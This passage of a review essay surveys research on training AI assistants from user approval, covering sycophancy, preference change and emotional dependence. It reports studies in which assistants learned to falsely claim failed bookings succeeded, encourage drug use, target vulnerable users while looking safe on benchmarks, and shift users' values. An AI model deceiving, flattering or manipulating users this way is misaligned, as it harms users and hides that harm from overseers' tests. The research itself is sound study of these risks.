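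This is close to the four steps above, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the company changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account includes a measure of whether users ended up worse off. OpenAI caught the problem within days because the flattery was blatant. A milder version might well have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

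### Experiments with simulated and real users

The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tried training on thumbs alone. Their users were simulated. Language models played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers set them up to reward bad behaviour in certain situations. The assistant, Meta's small Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, had already been through safety training. The researchers repeatedly collected ratings and retrained it on them, in four settings:

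- **Therapy talk.** Users described a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage them.
- **Booking help.** A booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users disliked hearing about errors. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice about a risky choice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks.
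- **Political questions.** Users rewarded agreement, and the assistant came to agree even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement of harmful plans. The assistant could identify these users from background details, such as a hint that someone was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, it learned to encourage their plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this assistant and the original.

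The researchers tried two ways to prevent the damage. First, they added ordinary safety data to the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the assistant looked safer than it was. They also had another model screen out conversations with harmful replies before each round. Screening often helped, but in the booking setting it led the assistant to stop claiming that failed bookings had gone through and use a subtler tactic, steering people away from booking.

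The experiment shows that training on approval can override earlier safety training and that average scores can hide this. It doesn't show how often real people reward such replies. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over longer horizons, up to ten steps, was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. The assistant also learned mostly discrete harmful acts. A reviewer who read its reply encouraging someone to take drugs would have objected immediately.

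Meta has since tried something similar on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's assistant would receive a heart emoji, and added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one, and safety scores fell too. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

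The assistant became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so farewells had received more of them. In the most strongly trained version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the assistant sometimes said it turn after turn to users who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Training on approval therefore doesn't necessarily keep people talking, and here it made the product worse in a way that probably shortened conversations.

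Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted retention. New users whose share of hearted replies on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. Retention covers a longer period than a single rating, but it only measures whether users return.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

The case for this mechanism is weaker if people don't much like being agreed with. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three public datasets of human judgements, using a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user. For each dataset, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one.

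The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where paid workers played the user, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between models. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference also involved claims that deserved agreement, such as correct statements of fact.

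This counts against the idea that human ratings generally teach models to flatter. Yet when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the kind that arise in disputes with partners and friends, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, against −2.3 in Community Alignment. Training can also amplify a weak preference. If 55% of raters prefer one of two replies that a model would otherwise give equally often, the formula used for Ruth's example predicts that the model will give the preferred reply 69% of the time at $\beta = 0.25$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the judgements without training a model on them, so their study can't show whether this happens in practice.

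Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the preference is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share the mistake in the question. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are riskier than comparisons by independent raters. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude also found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

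### Alignment myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term *alignment myopia* for a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They argue that developers treat what users prefer in the moment as a reliable proxy for what will benefit users and society over time. They compare near-term benefits with possible long-term harms in four areas: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. For example, a tired worker gets immediate help with an idea but may lose some of the judgement needed to check that help.

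They also draw a lesson from recommender systems, which choose what people see in online feeds. Platforms first optimised for clicks and views, and later for what they called long-term value, which they usually measured as retention or continued engagement. Extending the time horizon therefore doesn't help much if developers still measure the wrong thing.

Denton and colleagues concede that training isn't the only driver of the harms they list, and that alignment is one point of intervention among many. An assistant trained without human ratings could still weaken a student's skills by doing all her homework correctly. A lonely person might withdraw from friends because a chatbot is always available. In such cases the harm comes from the system's usefulness or availability, and a less agreeable model might change little. Most of the studies in their review follow how people use AI without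 comparing models trained in different ways, so they can show that harm occurs, but seldom that short-sighted training caused it.

Ratings given at the end of a session will tend to favour an assistant that does a student's homework over one that makes her try first, because it saves her effort. These ratings do not include later effects on her learning, so training on them does not correct the preference.

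### Whether newer training methods have weakened the mechanism

An optimist could argue that this mechanism applies to an earlier generation of assistants, since developers now rely more on written principles and OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before launch.

Written principles can also reward sycophancy unintentionally, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded it anyway. Those for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on instructions that emphasised each of twenty values and on instructions that emphasised its opposite. On average, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained on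 the values, 36.9% when trained on their opposites and 37.9% when trained on neutral instructions. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

The same study provides the best evidence here on current levels of sycophancy. It tested 14 commercial and open models with 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement, for instance through flattery or an appeal to authority. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models close to zero. Developers can evidently make this behaviour very rare, though some haven't. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT‑5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. The test was deliberately difficult, so these rates don't measure sycophancy in everyday use.

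On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% with those who seemed open to it, although closed-minded users may need correction more. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT‑4o Mini. Many assistants now store information about their users, so tests without a profile may understate how often assistants agree inappropriately with regular users. The profiles and users were invented, however, and the profile's effect shrank when a long conversation separated it from the question.

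The optimist is probably right about blatant flattery in the best models. But Denton and colleagues point out that methods based on written principles still mostly assess isolated answers, and so does the sycophancy test. Someone would have to follow Ruth for three months to find out whether ninety evenings of acceptable replies harmed her, and then feed the result back into training to correct the assistant.

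## When the system changes what the user wants

Suppose someone follows Ruth for three months and then asks how it went. She says she is glad of the assistant and would now rather talk to it about her relationship than to her partner. That answer would have alarmed her on the first evening. If the conversations helped cause this change, a developer who trains the assistant on her answer will reward it for changing what she wants.

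*Preference change* is a shift in what a user wants that interaction with the system helps to cause. Where this can happen, the instruction "satisfy the user's preferences" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether to follow the user's preferences before, during or after the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem formally and compares eight ways to complete the instruction.

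They begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it follows her earlier wishes by overruling her current ones.

So far the assistant hasn't caused the conflict. But suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes Alice, so she stops worrying, eats badly and is truly satisfied. She ends up approving of what happened, though she would have been horrified by it at the start. Carroll and colleagues ask whether we should still call this assistant aligned.

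### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states $S$ that the world can be in, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R$ that scores each step and never changes. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over $H$ steps.

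Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions. A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* is

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle, \qquad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each $\theta$ is a cognitive state the person could be in, including anything that affects how she judges events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function now covers the person as well as the world, so one action can change both. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score she would give a step if she were in state $\theta$, even if she is in a different state when the step happens. For example, someone sober can want her friends to take her car keys when she is drunk, knowing that she will object.

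Each step therefore has several scores, and the model doesn't specify which of them to add up. If one policy is best by every set of values the person could come to have, it is the natural choice, although some ways of adding up the scores can still favour another policy. If no policy is best by every set of values, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and whoever picks an objective makes a value judgement.

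Carroll and colleagues argue that the choice remains even if we treat the person's state as part of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. On the most natural reading, this function scores each step by the values she holds at that moment, which is already a choice and has some unwelcome results.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. He would score the two actions as follows:

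| Action | By his original values | By his altered values |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

*Real-time reward* scores each step by the values Bob has when it happens. The first exposure scores −100, because he still has his original values, and each later one scores +100. Over $H$ steps the totals are

$$\text{always show: } -100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2), \qquad \text{do nothing: } 10H$$

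Over two steps, showing the content earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and the gap grows with each further step. For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that earns the most is to convert Bob and keep him converted. This can happen without anyone intending it, because Bob's reactions are part of the environment that training can exploit.

Over ten steps, the ranking depends entirely on whose scores count:

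| Values used for scoring | Always show | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's altered values | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| His values at each step | 800 | 100 |
| The values he ends up with | 1,000 | 100 |

A defender of real-time reward could object that the result depends on the scores chosen for the example. If Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score for the first exposure should reflect all the time he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two versions of Bob could keep doing this indefinitely. They also doubt that scores from before and after such a change can be compared on the same scale.

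Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two sets of values, no randomness and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average score after the change can exceed the best average available without it, every optimal policy causes the change over a long enough horizon.

This complicates the remedy of counting more days. A longer horizon removed the advantage of reassurance in Ruth's numerical example because the extra days included a downside, but in Bob's case the extra days include his approval after the system has changed him. Both effects could occur in one product. Clickbait gets clicks now but loses users' trust later, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also allows for slower kinds of influence, such as building a habit.

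Maximising real-time reward can even lead a system to influence a person in ways she never wants. Suppose she scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone both before and after the influence, but the system would still influence her at every step except the last, because she gives both options higher scores afterwards. Training on thumbs-up ratings could have the same weakness if a developer used their total over a long conversation and some replies made users rate later ones more generously.

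### Holding the assistant to the original preferences

An obvious fix is to score every outcome by the values the person had at the start, an objective Carroll and colleagues call *initial reward*. This protects Bob's original values if the system meets him while he still holds them. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when they first meet, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he returns to his old outlook on his own. This problem is called *reward lock-in*. Retraining at intervals may not solve it, because a developer who asks the converted Bob what he wants will get the same answer each time.

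A therapy chatbot could do something similar. Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn his preferences. If they then train the chatbot to satisfy those preferences over many conversations, it may keep encouraging patterns he would otherwise have come to question.

Scoring an assistant's actions by the user's initial values can also push the user away from those values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it. By his initial values, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though each step then scores −10 by his new values. Under real-time reward, the best policy is to leave him alone, which avoids making him miserable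 but leaves his main ambition unfulfilled.

Derek's case is harder than Bob's because the assistant need not mislead him, and it isn't obvious that his later unhappiness should outweigh what he most wanted to do.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues tested eight objectives on examples like these, and each failed somewhere:

| Objective | Whose values count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
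| Real-time reward | The person's values at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The values she ends up with | Converts Bob even over a single step, since only the converted Bob's score counts |
| Initial reward | The values she started with | Locks in bad starting values; makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had at each step without the system | Can't help her improve on where she was heading; still makes Derek a poet |
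| Constrained real-time reward | Her values at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Rules out useful teaching or therapy that changes her outlook; often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her current values, one step ahead | Favours clickbait; makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and choosing Derek's ambition makes him a poet |
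| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to have must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction, as with Bob |

The last objective, Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, is the researchers' own. It also rules out a policy if another permitted policy is better by one set of values and no worse by any other. It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but the present Taylor and both future selves agree that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. Such agreement is probably rare when a person's values change a lot.

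Ordinary preference training resembles more than one of these objectives, depending on what counts as a step. If a step is one word or word fragment, the training resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected their frame of mind. Flattery, an authoritative tone or withheld information can then raise the score. If a step is a whole turn of conversation, the training resembles myopic reward. These comparisons rest on strong simplifying assumptions, including that the rater is the user. A paid rater usually judges someone else's conversation, so training rewards influence over the rater, and any influence over Ruth is a side effect.

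No formula that uses only the scores can be right every time. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob, yet many people would approve of nudging her and disapprove of converting him. The cases differ in the kind of change and how it comes about, which the scores leave out.

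### Learning, persuasion and growth

A person can change what she asks for without changing what she fundamentally wants. If Lonnie learns that milk will make him worse, he stops wanting it, but he wanted to get better all along. Somebody who refuses a second breakfast may still like breakfast as much as before. Carroll and colleagues agree that such cases should generally not count as changes of values. Their model groups both kinds of change together because current methods of learning from human feedback can't reliably distinguish them.

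False beliefs can make it look as if a user's preferences have changed, and a rough test is whether she still wants the same thing after learning the truth. Suppose Ruth stops raising the subject with her partner because the assistant has convinced her that he is only tired. If she learns that he isn't and wants to talk to him again, the assistant had changed her beliefs. If she still prefers the assistant, her preferences have probably changed too.

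Persuasion can change beliefs or values. An argument for exercise may teach Diana something about her health. Praising her every time she exercises may make her enjoy it without teaching her anything.

Ordinary growth also changes what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people give more weight to emotionally meaningful relationships as they age, and that they often value an option more after choosing it. Even asking about a preference can help form it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor gives its survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran conclude that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and criticise ParetoUD for tending to recommend inaction.

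They also divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These layers help describe how deeply Ruth's preferences have changed. If she wants quick comfort more often, the change may be shallow and easy to reverse. If she no longer cares whether her partner knows what worries her, the change is much deeper, though her nightly ratings might look the same in both cases.

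Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person's values would have developed if the system had done nothing. That baseline is hard to establish for an assistant in daily use, and the values a person would have developed without the system aren't necessarily better for them. Ruth might have grown more resentful without the assistant, in which case its influence could have been an improvement.

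### Which changes are legitimate

Awareness of an influence is an imperfect test of whether the influence is legitimate. Someone who notices an influence can object to it, but children absorb many tastes from their families without noticing, and few people would call all of those tastes illegitimate. A person can also notice herself forming a habit and be unable to stop.

Consent seems stronger. Diana could sign up for the nudges on a morning when she has energy, and Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests. But Alice then tried to withdraw her consent, and it is unclear whether she could. For larger changes, people may not know what they are agreeing to. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard, who argue that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. Consent is most convincing for small changes that a person can understand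 in advance and easily reverse.

A third candidate is later endorsement. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges that it left her better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Bob, for example, is glad of his conversion once it has happened. Pettigrew therefore asks for approval both before and after the nudge. He means an overall judgement that gives some weight to the person's values at other times, so Diana might approve of the nudge overall even while she is tired and doesn't want it.

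This stricter test rejects Bob's conversion, but it also rejects some changes that turn out well. A teenager who is made to practise the piano may see no value in it at the time, even when she considers her life as a whole, and still be grateful at thirty. An assistant bound by the test couldn't push her to practise. That may be a reasonable limit for a commercial product, even if it would be too strict for a parent.

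Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system may change a person over time. One restricts conflict between her layers of preference, and another restricts how much she would regret the overall course of events. They measure that regret by the values she has at the end, so the converted Bob would pass the regret test. For this reason, they propose separate safeguards against manipulation and distorted beliefs, and protecting Bob would depend mostly on those.

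Later endorsement is better evidence when the person can still judge the influence. Bob's approval would count for little if the material had also taught him to distrust anyone who might correct him. One could ask Ruth again after she has spent a few weeks without the assistant and learned how its developers trained it and how her habits have changed. Her approval would then be much more convincing, though it wouldn't prove that the change was good for her.

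### Experiments on attitudes and values

Researchers have shown that AI systems can shift people's attitudes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had biased towards one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

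*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. Its 2,582 participants, a figure given in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*, answered survey questions on contested subjects such as the death penalty. Some saw autocomplete suggestions that deliberately favoured one side. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that their attitudes moved towards the favoured side, even among people who used none of the suggested text. Participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views. Warning some people about the bias beforehand and telling others afterwards did not help.

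This is evidence against relying on awareness as a safeguard, at least in the form of a general warning. But the researchers chose the direction of the bias, so the study doesn't show that an assistant trained on approval would push people in any particular direction. An attitude to the death penalty is also quite different from what a person wants in her own life. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* calls for the same caution, because it found a change in judgement rather than in preference. People judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed their answer on about a third of the trials where a biased AI disagreed with them, and working with it increased their own bias.

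*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) came closer to measuring values. In this preregistered experiment, 200 US adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. For the second dilemma, some talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a comparison group read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. The researchers instructed the chatbots to act as thinking partners and not to recommend a decision or promote any values.

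People who had talked to a chatbot then gave more priority to personal interests, relative to social ones, than the comparison group did. The effect was small to medium (d = 0.37 to 0.51, depending on the chatbot) and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. How people rated the chatbot didn't predict how much their values changed, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the effect. The effect had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI.

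Some effects last for weeks. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot that had been prompted to change people's moral judgements shifted those judgements for two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. One 30-minute exercise that was designed to change people's values, and didn't use AI, still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

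### What remains unshown about lasting change

None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use, and the longer-lasting effects came from attempts to change people's minds. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found faded, so it could matter little, but it could matter a good deal to someone like Ruth, who renews it every evening. Repeated small shifts might add up, or people might get used to the influence and correct for it. An experiment with a single session can't show which happens.

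The link to training is also uncertain. Carroll and colleagues show that some objectives would reward a system for changing its users' preferences, but they assume that the system can change them and that the designer knows how people's values respond to the system. They tested the objectives only on simple invented examples. Williams and colleagues trained an assistant on user approval, but the users were simulated, so the experiment couldn't show how real people's preferences would change.

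A convincing test would randomly assign people to assistants that differ only in their training and measure what they want from the product and from other parts of their lives. It would repeat the measurements after several weeks without the assistant and after correcting any false beliefs. Growing demand for AI companionship, for example, would be better evidence of a lasting change in preferences if it persisted after both the break and the corrections.

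## Emotional dependence on AI systems

One large experiment provides part of such a test. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned British adults to warmer or colder versions of a single model and followed them for four weeks. On the last day, people who had talked to the warmer versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers, several of whom also wrote the paper on socioaffective alignment, didn't ask again after a break, so the shift may have faded. Their main subject was emotional dependence, a term used in several different senses in the literature.

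### Reliance, attachment, dependence and addiction

Ruth talks to the assistant every evening, so she relies on it. *Reliance* is regular use of a system for a task or for support, and it may be good for her. We can't tell whether it is from the amount of use alone. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use a system the same amount may casually enjoy it, get a little extra reassurance from it, or have made it central to how they manage their feelings.

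*Attachment* is a kind of emotional bond. *Human-AI attachment* sets out its classic signs, which psychologists first described in relationships between people. An attached person seeks closeness and feels distress at separation. They turn to the other for comfort when upset (a "safe haven") and draw enough security from the bond to go off and do other things (a "secure base"). Most people have several attachments and benefit from them.

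*Dependence* is reliance that continues or grows even as its benefit falls, or that the person finds hard to give up. If the assistant's replies comfort Ruth less each week but she asks more often, she has become dependent, whether or not she feels affection for it.

*Addiction* is a stronger claim. Researchers who apply it to chatbots borrow criteria from behavioural addictions such as gaming. Under these criteria, the activity dominates a person's life (salience), they need more of it for the same effect (tolerance), they feel bad without it (withdrawal), and it disrupts their normal functioning. According to the July 2026 review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, there is no official clinical diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

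Studies of emotional dependence on AI often treat different processes as the same thing. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications and found that their labels refer to different processes. Only 22 reported original data, and Yan rated 16 of those as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Questionnaires can also set very low thresholds for dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists one that classed 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent. That questionnaire probably counts a lot of ordinary use as dependence.

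### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but not always. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge made the distinction central to a theory of addiction, in which a user can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. Kirk and colleagues also describe milder, more common cases, such as phone use that crowds out sleep or exercise.

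A thumbs-up mostly records liking, while a return visit is closer to a record of wanting, so one can fall while the other rises.

### The four-week trial

Kirk and colleagues needed a way to make one model more or less eager for a relationship without changing much else. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, on about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a cold one. They then added it to the model's internal state at one layer:

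$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the original state, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. The trial steered Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At the highest dose, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, disclosed things about itself and showed an interest in the user; at the lowest, it was formal and impersonal. Users can easily get a model to drop a style set by a developer's written instructions, but in preliminary tests the steered model hardly changed its style when simulated users asked it to.

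The main study enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population on age, gender and race. They talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomised the dose (about 400 people per dose), the subject (personal and emotional topics or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 90% of participants finished. A separate group of 1,506 had one session and then no contact with the AI for a month. They came from the same pool but weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

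After each conversation, people rated how engaging the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the two warm versions scored 11 points higher than the two cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. The warm versions' ratings fell by 0.17 points a session and the cold versions' rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people rating the cold versions as more engaging over time. Helpfulness ratings didn't differ between the warm and cold versions.

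Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues used as their measure of separation distress. These ratings were 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. They rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. The warm versions also raised people's sense that the AI understood them by 10 points on average, but that sense declined over the month.

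Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Attachment to the AI could explain this, but so could regret at the end of a pleasant, paid routine, since 93% agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't depend on self-report, so at the end they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend some unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. Of those in the month-long study, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. Goodbye rates didn't differ significantly on average between warm and cold versions, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

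People who had used the warm versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher at the end, after adjustment for their initial answers. A single session had no detectable effect on this rating a month later.

### One more person in 23

Average liking fell with the warm versions while average distress rose, but these averages could come from different people. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated a trend for each participant and sorted people by its direction:

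| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signals of dependency in the 23.0% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less. That figure covers all participants, including those who had the coldest version, so it doesn't measure the effect of a warm model. The sorting also depends only on the direction of change, so it groups people whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly with people who changed dramatically.

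To isolate the effect of warmth, they used a measure from epidemiology, the *number needed to harm*. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{p_{\text{exposed}} - p_{\text{comparison}}}$$

Working back from the published ratios, about 25% of people with a warm model showed the pattern, against about 21% of those with a cold one, which is one additional person for every 23 given a warm model. The difference was larger between people who had emotional conversations with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a cold one, at roughly 27% against 18%, or one additional person for every 11. This second comparison is probably closer to how people use companion apps, and the evidence for it is stronger. The first result is borderline because the researchers tested only for an increase, and it would barely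 have reached the usual significance threshold if they had also tested for a decrease.

The additional person in 23 counted under the measure called "harm" had a worrying pattern of ratings, which may or may not lead to anything worse.

Participants also filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between users of the warm and cold versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health didn't differ detectably either. Kirk and colleagues emphasise that the warm versions brought no benefit. The confidence interval also rules out all but a very small average harm to emotional health from the warmth itself, at least over a month.

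The choice of topic made a small difference. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved and the emotional group was about the same. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations may have been a missed chance to improve emotional health more than a cause of harm, but this relies on the comparison with the single-session group, which they didn't randomise. People felt better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this effect also shrank over the month.

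### What approval would select

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (0.5), and people liked the warmest version less. Training on approval would therefore tend to produce an assistant with moderate warmth, the level at which users became most attached, and would be unlikely to produce an extremely affectionate one. A developer who made an overly warm companion less warm could even increase its users' attachment.

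Kirk and colleagues had GPT‑4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to compare this peak with products on the market. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, and scores had risen each year. Most of those models now have successors, so the comparison may be out of date.

Waiting before asking people to rate an answer would have been only a partial remedy in this trial. First-day ratings greatly exaggerated the long-run appeal of the warm versions, and using ratings from the fourth week would have cut their lead by 62%, but those ratings would still have favoured warmth. In Ruth's numerical example the preference reversed after twenty days, whereas in this trial it had not reversed after twenty sessions. If both trends continued in a straight line, they would cross about twelve sessions later, but people may well stop tiring of the warm models before then. A later rating of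 how engaging a model is would also still measure liking, so it could miss the growth in wanting.

Several features of the trial limit what it shows about training. The researchers set the model's warmth directly and didn't train any model on user approval. Steering towards warmth also made the model much more sycophantic on standard tests, so some of the effects could come from flattery. Participants had to talk to the model on a schedule, so they couldn't show that they wanted it by coming back more often, which is the behaviour a company would see.

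### Assigned use and heavy use in the ChatGPT studies

Earlier evidence came from two linked studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released in March 2025. The first was a trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a chatbot with a businesslike voice or talk to one with a more expressive voice. It also randomly assigned them personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot.

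The comparisons between assigned groups give little support to the worry that a more humanlike product creates more dependence. On a scale of emotional dependence from 1 to 5, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than people who typed, and people with the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower. Those assigned personal topics scored 0.06 lower than those who could choose freely. All of these differences are tiny, and average dependence was low, at 1.45 after the first week.

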